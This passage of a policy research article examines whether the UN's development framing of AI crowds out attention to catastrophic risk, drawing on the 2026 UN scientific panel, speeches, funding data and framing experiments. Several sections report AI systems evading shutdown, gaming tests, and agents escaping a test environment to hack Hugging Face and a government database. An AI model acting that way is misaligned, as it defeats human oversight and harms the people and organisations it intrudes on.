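The Dialogue's purpose changed more. In the zero draft, finding ways for AI to serve the SDGs was one function among several, and safety was not on the list. Governments added safe AI in the first revision. In the second, the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, they made the SDGs and digital divides the purpose of the whole Dialogue and also moved safe AI to the top of the list of topics. The adopted list also includes human oversight of AI but does not mention loss of control.

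The Assembly created the panel for a different purpose, to promote scientific understanding, and the panel's main task does not refer to the SDGs. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. The panel can publish short briefs on particular subjects as well as an annual report, while the Dialogue meets for at most two days a year.

### Geneva, July 2026

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), it warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave two main reasons:

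- **Misuse:** advanced systems may allow novices to do harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.
- **Loss of control:** nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel added that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. Passing a test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves afterwards.

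The 40 members come from every region, including eight from African countries, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the group. Bengio's views on catastrophe are well known, but the report reflects a broad consensus among the members, though each need not endorse every point. It is scientific advice that does not represent the views of the UN or any government, and it does not commit anyone to act.

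Most of the report covers subjects other than catastrophic risk. Of its eight main findings, one is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure and govern them, and another concerns AI agents, which can act with little supervision. Four deal with the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, its uneven benefits, poorer countries' lack of influence, and the conditions that make AI useful. The last two are about shared facts and human rights. The panel cited the screening of more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease as an example of what AI can do where follow-up care exists.

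The panel also connected the two subjects. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and poorer countries have fewer means of coping with misuse. The panel therefore listed national and regional AI safety institutes among the ways to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to use and shape AI. A government could justify building such an institute on development grounds and use it to test for catastrophic risks.

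Open models, however, widen access but make misuse harder to prevent. When a developer lets anyone download a model, a poorer country can adapt it to local needs, keep sensitive data within its borders and use it without fear that a foreign company will cut off access. But the developer can no longer see who uses the model or intervene, and users can remove its safeguards. The panel rated developers' ability to limit misuse of such models as "almost none". It rated their control over closed models as the best available, though still insufficient.

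UN members had already classed open AI models among "digital public goods" in the Compact and made them a topic of the Dialogue. If open models become capable enough to help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, sharing them will conflict with preventing catastrophe. More discussion time will not remove this conflict, so governments will have to choose which models to spread.

Press coverage emphasized catastrophic risk. In India, Business Standard ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). In a UN News interview republished by Global Issues, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious use. In the same set of interviews, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two chairs, described a different worst case,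 in which developing countries would fall so far behind that they could never catch up.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the Dialogue on 6 July with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). He put safety first, but the organisers' proposed themes put it third. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists safe AI after AI's opportunities and implications, and after the AI divide.

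*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part. It identifies access to AI technology as a subject on which governments could build, because it recurred throughout the participants' statements, suited the UN's work on development and might produce actual commitments. The statements offered very little on which forum could keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Participants were also divided over human rights, which the Group of 77's joint statement did not mention.

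Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the protection of children as the summary's most prominent recurring theme. Almost every government can agree to protect children from AI, whatever it thinks about loss of control or the price of computing power. The Center observes that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to go beyond what everyone will accept.

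In Geneva, the scientists spoke most plainly about catastrophe, Guterres spoke of safety in general, and the governments kept returning to access. This pattern could mean that development is crowding out concern about catastrophic risk among governments. It could also mean that most governments had never thought much about the risk, since they have no frontier developers at home and few staff who can assess a model. The panel reported that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

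### New York, September 2026

Two months later, most statements at the annual debate of heads of state and government mentioned AI. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a UN count of 128 out of 194, up from five statements four years earlier. (Global Issues counted 135 leaders for the same week, so the total depends on the counting method.) Shortly before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three "existential threats", so he apparently saw no need to choose between worrying about runaway AI and worrying about inequality.

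*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Bangladesh warned of an "artificial intelligence divide". South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules, and Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape them. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its priorities.

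Nigeria came closest to rejecting talk of risk in the name of development. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used for war, but weighed this against its potential benefits for health care, education, farming and productivity. Under the same president, Nigeria had joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, which listed loss of control among the risks. Shettima's remark suggests that a government can come to see talk of danger as a threat to its development, though one line in a speech does not cancel Nigeria's earlier positions.

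Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was more careful. He said that his government took seriously the calls to slow the development of frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is that if a few countries and companies have the most capable models when the slowdown begins, they will keep their lead, and everyone else will need their permission to catch up.

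Something like this had already happened on a small scale. The panel's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model and others like it found serious flaws in widely used software in early 2026. The developers withheld these models from the public and gave access to a select group of organisations. This was a sensible precaution, but it left most countries without access. Dar was attaching a condition to safety measures rather than opposing them.

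The Democratic Republic of Congo wanted both a say in AI governance and resources. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for building AI capacity, and noted that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

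The bluntest dismissals of AI risk came from two governments that have turned against the SDGs. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, and argued that government control would let some people limit what everyone else could create. President Donald Trump called concern about AI risks a "hoax". Hostility to AI safety rules can therefore arise without a development framing.

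Other leaders asked for much more on safety. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the appeal for stronger human oversight that France did not sign. Its supporters want testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and they want governments to explore setting up an international institution. The Norwegian government said that 22 leaders supported the call at its launch, or about 11% of the UN's membership if each represented a different member state. The call is not binding.

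Two days later, France held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI as president of the Security Council. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control. France argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with dangerous uses easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to cooperate.

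The limits that the General Assembly set for the panel and the Dialogue do not apply to the Security Council, so the Council can discuss subjects that fit awkwardly in a forum on the SDGs. But the US has a veto there, and Michael Kratsios repeated its opposition in New York, saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The incidents of 2026

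Attention to severe risk at the UN rose sharply between 2024 and late 2026, and the development framing did not weaken. The Compact still governs the UN's work on digital technology, the Dialogue's purpose is still to advance the SDGs, and developing countries pressed their claims harder than before. Because the framing stayed in place, it cannot by itself explain the rise.

Recent events are a much better explanation. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Leading researchers and company executives were also publicly warning about the next generation of systems. Leaders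 who had never thought much about loss of control now had examples to discuss.

The incidents are only part of the explanation. The panel published its warning on 1 July, before the attack on Hugging Face could have influenced it, and the Assembly had created the panel a year earlier. When the agents escaped, the UN already had a group of scientists with the authority to investigate. The panel used its power to issue short briefs to explain what had happened, just as the Assembly opened in September. Diplomats had removed "early warnings" from the panel's mandate, but it still gave one, and the United Nations now describes it as an "early-warning system".

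The development framing may have modestly increased attention to catastrophic risk here. Governments that cared mainly about development agreed to a panel on "opportunities, risks and impacts", which gave scientists a way to raise catastrophic risk with all UN member states. It is impossible to know whether these governments would have accepted a panel on severe risks alone, but the US-led resolution and the Compact suggest that they would at least have asked for something on development in return.

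A comparison of the UN's own forums points the other way. The panel, whose main task does not mention the SDGs, and the Security Council, which deals with peace and security, addressed catastrophic risk most clearly. The Dialogue, whose declared purpose is the SDGs, addressed it less. A development framing could have caused that difference, but so could who was involved. Scientists wrote the panel's report, France chose the Council's subject, and the Dialogue was open to everyone. Leaders might also have said even more about catastrophe in September if fewer had come to talk about access.

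### Speeches and commitments

The rise is mostly in talk. By late 2026 the Assembly had not agreed on a limit on dangerous capabilities, a duty to report incidents or a system of inspection. The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Security Council briefing did not create any of these. The most specific agreement in the NYU Center's account of September is a narrow deal on AI incidents that the US and China struck outside the UN's universal forums.

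Governments had not made firm commitments to development at the expense of catastrophic risk. They had created two new bodies, the panel and the Dialogue, but had promised little on either subject. The capacity fund that DR Congo supported was still a proposal, and the Assembly had told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and with voluntary contributions.

Guterres tried to change this on 23 November by calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). As Secretary-General, he cannot make governments accept such a framework.

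The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs. Its co-chairs, unlike the first pair, have to seek agreement among governments on priority areas for AI governance. If severe risk is missing from the list of priorities after a year of incidents and warnings, the case that development goals have crowded it out at the UN will be much stronger than it is now. The list will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

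## Does money follow the framing?

By late 2026, governments, foundations and UN officials had announced billions of dollars for AI in development, but much of the money had yet to appear. Over the previous two years, one of the main funders of work on catastrophic risk had increased its AI safety commitments about sixfold. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that development has drawn money away from catastrophic risk, though it might have been larger still without the development framing. No known dataset links how donors framed AI to what they then funded, so the best available evidence comes from budgets, donors' own explanations, and older cases in which a new priority entered the aid system.

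### Pledges and payments

Current AI, a partnership that pays for open datasets and software, began at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its funders include the French government, Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation, another funder, hopes the partnership will prevent the harms of AI as well as spread its benefits in fields such as health care and education.

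The proposed Global Fund for AI would help the poorest countries acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models. It would rely on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies, under the plan in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). At the New Delhi summit, António Guterres said his $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). Five months later he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

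Announcements of this kind often come before the money, and until a fund has money, it cannot divert any from work on catastrophic risk. In early 2025, for example, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. According to the UN report, in several cases nobody has clearly identified where the money will come from.

Large American foundations are also at an early stage. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, reports that ten of them made a joint pledge in October 2025 to Humanity AI, a programme on AI and the public interest. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards, from May 2026.

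*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving, has the most detailed figures on funding for work on catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is an American funder that also supports global health and farm animal welfare. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

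The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, funds work on both AI's benefits and its safety. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its chair, Bret Taylor, announced programmes on disease, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", which covers dangers from advanced AI. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants have since grown quickly, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news story about the same tax filing.

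| Fund | Main purpose | Pledge, target or plan | Committed or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Open data and tools | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million at launch | MacArthur Foundation |
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | AI capacity in the poorest countries | $1–3 billion to start | None known | United Nations |
| Humanity AI | AI in the public interest | $500 million | About $18 million by May 2026 | Cummings |
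| OpenAI Foundation | Disease, jobs, communities, AI resilience | $25 billion in the long term for disease and AI resilience | $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026, with several hundred million paid | Taylor; IT之家 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Technical research, security, training and recruitment | Over $1 billion in 2026 | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
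| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Reducing biological risks | No figure | $65 million in 2025, over $150 million so far in 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Alignment Project | Research on human control of AI | No figure | £27 million, with 60 first grants | AI Security Institute |

The largest sums for development are still targets, while the largest for catastrophic risk are mostly commitments. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025. But these figures do not show which cause gets more money overall, because they leave out development banks, which already pay for some AI projects, and the AI companies' own safety teams. They also cover different periods, and a commitment may take years to pay out.

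### Donors that pay for both

Coefficient Giving increased its spending on AI safety in the same years that the summits turned to growth and access. It says it did so mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, and because it wants safety organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Neither reason concerns how governments frame AI, so the increase is not evidence that the development framing drew money to AI safety.

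Coefficient Giving also gave more to the world's poor. In 2026 it increased its funding to $175 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. Both budgets grew, so neither has obviously lost money to the other. Coefficient Giving says that mainly a shortage of staff stops it from doing more on AI and biosecurity, and it has separate programmes for global health.

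Coefficient Giving is using development money from its global health budget to fund work on the risks of AI, though mostly not the catastrophic ones. One of its newer programmes, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, invites proposals on how global health funders should respond to AI and how emerging economies could cope with AI's effects on jobs. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the programme's budget at $10–30 million and stresses that the call is not for new AI tools.

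The OpenAI Foundation combines its aims more closely, with a single $25 billion commitment covering both disease and AI resilience. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that the foundation has announced $100 million in first grants for life sciences and, in September 2026, more than $125 million for scientific datasets. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba put the first grants for resilience at more than $130 million. These cover engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and control of AI models, but also the effects of AI on young people, so the amount for catastrophic risk is probably lower.

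These grants are a poor test of how a development framing affects funding, because little of the money on the benefits side is for poorer countries. The first life sciences programme is on Alzheimer's disease, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 non-profits in the United States. The foundation is also not short of assets. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 is about 0.6% of the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025, although nearly all of that $167 billion was a stake in OpenAI rather than cash.

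Governments also fund both. At the Bletchley summit, Britain's Foreign Office announced £38 million towards an £80 million programme on AI for development, with Canada and the Gates Foundation among its partners. Britain and Canada now also support the Alignment Project. But the Foreign Office pays for the development programme from its aid budget, while the science ministry pays for the AI Security Institute. Spending more on an African language dataset therefore doesn't directly reduce the institute's budget, though both ministries request money from the same Treasury.

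Private money for safety is even less connected to aid budgets. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. If that money arrives, it will come from people who got rich from AI companies, and development ministries have never had a claim on it.

### India's AI budget

Displacement should be easier to detect where one ministry pays for both aims. The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), or about $1.25 billion at the time. The government promised on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, to make AI "work for India", and told parliament that the mission fits the country's development goals. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, breaks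 the budget down by pillar, and the table adds each pillar's share.

| Pillar | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
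| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety pillar's share is about 0.2% (20.46 ÷ 10,371.92), or roughly $2.5 million over five years. That is a fifth of the amount for overheads and contingency.

Very little of even this funding is for catastrophic risk. The ministry lists eight projects under the pillar, mostly on bias, privacy, fairness and ways to explain or audit AI systems. One is on machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model, possibly including instructions for making a weapon. Another, a framework for testing large language models, includes risk assessment. It is not clear from the list whether either team works on severe dangers.

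Safety's share is tiny partly because computing is expensive and safety research is comparatively cheap. But even without the computing pillar, the share would be only 0.35%, so the government plainly gave safety a low priority in this budget.

However, safety's low priority doesn't prove that other spending displaced it. The mission was new, and there is no sign in the ministry's figures that the government cut an existing safety programme to pay for it. Ministers could have moved money from a larger safety proposal to start-ups, but the only evidence of that would be in earlier drafts of the budget or the testimony of people who negotiated it.

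The split also describes planned spending, and actual spending has fallen well short of the plan. The government cut the first year's budget from 552 crore to 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts actual spending that year at 19.24 crore. The government then cut the second year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore and budgeted 1,000 crore for the third. The first year's spending plus the budgets for the next two years comes to about 1,819 crore, or 18% of the five-year total.

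In its first year, the whole mission spent less than its plan reserves for safety over five years. Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that much of the spending so far has gone to computing subsidies and that the other pillars seem to get little. It puts these subsidies at more than 1,100 crore, over 85% of which supported Indian generative AI models. That total exceeds the spending in the budget documents to March 2026, so it may include money that the government had approved but not yet paid. Development projects for farms and clinics may have lost out to computing power, just as safety did.

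### HIV and other health aid

Researchers know much more about displacement in health aid, where donors rapidly increased their funding for HIV from the late 1990s. *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?*, a 2008 paper by the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman, compared donors' funding for HIV, population programmes, health systems and the control of other infectious diseases between 1992 and 2005, mainly using OECD data. HIV's share grew quickly while population aid stagnated, but total aid for health and population quadrupled, so funding for some other causes could also grow. Shiffman concluded that displacement was probably occurring, but that the growth in total aid had lessened it.

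A year later, Shiffman, Berlan and Hafner looked at health aid from 1998 to 2007, when the total roughly tripled. HIV's share rose from 5.5% to 47.2%, while the share for health systems fell from 62.3% to 23.9% and the share for population and reproductive health fell from 26.4% to 12.3%. The table converts these shares into amounts, with total health aid set at 100 in 1998 and 300 in 2007.

| Cause | Amount in 1998 | Amount in 2007 | Change |
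|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 5.5 | 142 | +136 |
| Health systems | 62 | 72 | +9 |
| Population and reproductive health | 26 | 37 | +11 |

Health systems' share fell by more than half, but the amount they received rose slightly, which is dilution. It is also crowding out if donors would have given health systems more than 72 units without the HIV campaign, but the totals can't show whether they would have. Alarm about HIV was one reason the total grew, so it would be wrong to assume that donors would have had 300 units to distribute without that alarm.

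In 2011, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani tried to get closer to cause and effect by using regressions to test whether countries that received more HIV aid received less for other diseases, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends over time. They found that HIV aid displaced money for malaria and for the health sector in general, but not for tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is a leading killer of people with HIV, so donors had reason to fund the two together. The malaria result could instead reflect donors responding to need. If HIV was spreading in a country while malaria was receding, aid would shift from malaria to HIV without any displacement.

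A new priority can also take staff, rather than money, away from other work. Karen Grépin studied health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010 and found that HIV aid crowded out childhood vaccinations in some countries, especially where health workers were scarcest. The aid may also have improved some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests, which clinics could provide alongside HIV care. Both effects fit the economists' model of an official with two tasks.

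Recipient governments may also change their own spending in response to aid. In 2010 Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Two years later, Batniji and Bendavid reanalysed the data and found that the effect was no longer significant once they removed outliers and unreliable figures. Researchers struggle to agree on how much displacement there is even with decades of aid statistics, and nobody has comparable statistics for AI.

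### What the Millennium Development Goals left out

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) preceded the SDGs. There were only eight, to be met by 2015, and they left out a lot. *The Power of Numbers* (2014), by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein, introduces a set of case studies on how the choice of targets for each goal affected policy priorities and the way people thought about the problem.

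Reproductive health is the clearest case. At a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, governments had agreed to aim for universal access by 2015. The original MDGs included only the narrower aim of reducing deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and a target on reproductive health was added only in 2007. In education, governments had adopted six broad aims in 2000, including adult literacy and better teaching, but the MDGs kept mainly primary schooling and equal numbers of girls and boys. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues found that the goals mobilised support for some causes but narrowed the agenda for others, and encouraged separate programmes with easily measured results.

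The fear about AI safety is similar, since catastrophic risk is also missing from the official goals. However, case studies like this can't establish how much money the omission cost. Reproductive health had powerful opponents, who helped keep it off the list. In 2001 the US also restored its ban on aid to foreign groups that provided or promoted abortion, and donors were turning to HIV at about the same time. All three could have held back money for family planning even if the MDGs had never existed.

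There is also evidence that being on the list did not guarantee more aid. In 2007 Thiele, Nunnenkamp and Dreher tested whether donors gave more to the countries and sectors that were furthest from the goals. They found that the MDGs did seem to shape aid for HIV, but that donors' support for primary education fell well short of their rhetoric. If being on the list brought little money, causes left off it may not have lost much. Similarly, the large assessment of the SDGs found that governments hardly moved any money to meet them.

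Catastrophic risk also differs from reproductive health in who funds it. Family planning depended on aid donors, who had signed up to the MDGs and reported their progress against them. Private funders who worry about losing control of AI have no such obligation, so the absence of an SDG on the subject gives them no reason to stop funding work on it.

### Climate finance and relabelled aid

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change. They also promised "new and additional" money, but never agreed on a baseline for measuring it. Donors could therefore meet the promise without spending more, by moving money from other aid or attaching a climate label to projects they would have paid for anyway.

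In *Climate or development* (2007), Axel and Katharina Michaelowa estimated that donors were already spending over 7% of aid on reducing greenhouse gas emissions at the turn of the century. They argued that such projects did little to reduce poverty and that other uses of the money would have done more. This reverses the usual worry about displacement, because development was the established aim and the global danger was the newer concern.

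Donors decide for themselves whether to mark a project as relevant to climate change in the OECD's statistics. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), the Michaelowas compared these marks with descriptions of the projects and found widespread over-reporting. They also found that donors' domestic politics helped to explain it, which suggests that some of the errors suited governments whose voters care about the climate, since those governments benefit from reporting more climate aid.

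Later checks also found the official figures too high, though by different amounts. In 2022 Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli trained a language model to classify 2.7 million aid projects from their descriptions. Their estimate of climate finance for 2016–2019 was about 64% lower than the official one. Their method could miss some genuine climate projects, because a short description may omit the climate component. The charity CARE examined 112 projects in detail in 2021 and found that donors had overstated money for adapting to climate change by 42%. In 2023 Reuters reporters found that the money counted as climate finance included Italian support for chocolate and gelato shops in Asia.

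Estimates of how much climate finance is additional depend almost entirely on the baseline. CARE concluded in 2023 that only 7% of public climate finance between 2011 and 2020 was new and additional. It counted money as additional only if the donor had already met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Few donors meet that target, so the result was bound to be low. If a donor doubled its aid from 0.2% to 0.4% of national income and spent the whole increase on flood defences, none of that increase would count as additional.

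These studies therefore mix relabeled aid with displaced aid. Suppose a donor gives 100 units of aid each year, including 10 for a rural road. If it starts calling the road a climate project, it reports 10 units of climate finance and nobody loses anything. If it cancels the road and builds a solar plant instead, it also reports 10 units, but the villagers have no road. Only the second change displaces other aid, and auditing the labels alone can't show which one happened.

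### Where AI budgets could compete

In all three cases, the old and new causes depended largely on the same donors. An aid ministry that had promised more for HIV or solar power had to consider whether to give less to something else. These budgets were not strictly fixed, as the growth in health aid shows, but they were limited in any one year. AI farm services and alignment research usually get their money from different sources, so funding one is less likely to displace the other.

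If governments do pay into the UN's Global Fund for AI, the money is more likely to come from other aid than from AI safety. GiveWell describes needs as greater in 2026 because of the previous year's aid cuts. With less aid available, a ministry's contribution to the fund might crowd out vaccination or food programmes rather than spending on catastrophic risk.

Competition is more plausible inside a single institution, where the same people divide one budget between safety and the benefits of AI. India's ministry could spend more on its safety pillar by cutting start-up finance, and the OpenAI Foundation could move money between disease and resilience. Grépin's findings suggest that a shortage of staff could be an even tighter limit than money. A small country may have only a handful of officials who understand AI, and a donor's project to build a data centre could occupy all of them.

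The way the UN's fund pays out money could make this worse. The plan is modeled partly on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to results. A similar fund for AI would pay when countries reached milestones in AI capacity. Officials might then neglect whatever the milestones did not measure, as in the economists' model.

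A safety milestone would reduce the problem, and the plan leaves room for one. The minimum it sets for every country includes the conditions for safe experiments with AI and enough expertise to write rules based on risk. If a country could earn money by training people to test models, the fund might increase work on severe dangers. But many of those testers would probably work on health and farming tools. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation support work of this kind through Evidence for AI in Health. The programme's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Decision Support Tools for Frontline Workers* offers money to study how AI advice works in clinics in Africa and Asia.

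The climate case also suggests that future statistics on AI safety spending could mislead. Donors already use broad labels. India's safety pillar is mostly about bias and privacy, and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes children's well-being. If governments promise to spend more on AI safety, some will be tempted to count ordinary cybersecurity or consumer protection as AI safety. The reported total would rise even if work on catastrophic risk did not, and dilution would be hard to spot.

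To test whether money follows the framing, researchers would need a record of each donor's AI grants over several years, with grants for catastrophic risk coded separately. They would also need the dates when each donor adopted or dropped a development framing. They could then compare donors that changed their framing with similar donors that did not. HIV researchers had something like this grant record in the OECD's database, but there is no such record for AI.

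Coefficient Giving's figures come closest to a time series, but they cover only three years of very rapid growth. Competition between causes is hard to see during growth, as it was in health aid, because a donor with more to give each year can increase funding for every cause. It would be easier to see if the value of AI companies dropped sharply, because the OpenAI Foundation and donors with fortunes in AI would have less to give to either cause and would have to choose which grants to cut.

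## Do people who hear about AI's benefits worry less about catastrophe?

We can't know what governments would have signed at the New Delhi summit without its development theme, but researchers can randomly assign people to see different messages about AI and compare their answers. A clear difference between the groups is then probably due to the messages. No known experiment tests whether a message about development makes people less concerned about an AI catastrophe, though several test similar questions.

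### Headlines about doom, bias and benefits

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the nearest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They examined whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does, as the editors of *Nature* had suggested. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results.

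In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

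The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, but chance could explain this rise more easily than the other two. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
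|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The numbers in brackets are adjusted P values. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment, about three or four tests (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5) would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

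The only result that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third study, where the estimate was +0.11. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 around that estimate, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

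Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

A stronger claim is that more worry about one AI danger increases worry about the others. The first study fits this claim, because people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third study, the rise was smaller and no longer significant after the adjustment. The experiments are therefore better evidence that worries don't compete strongly than that they increase each other.

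### The untested direction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Their result doesn't settle the reverse fear about development framing, that talk of present needs and benefits reduces concern about catastrophe. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones. Firmly held worries are probably harder to dislodge than ones that seem remote, so concern about catastrophe could be more fragile than concern about present harms.

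The group that read about AI's benefits received the message closest to a development framing. The article charts this group's ratings of existential risk, but the text doesn't estimate how they differed from the control group's or discuss the comparison. Hoes and Gilardi put their data and code in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate the difference.

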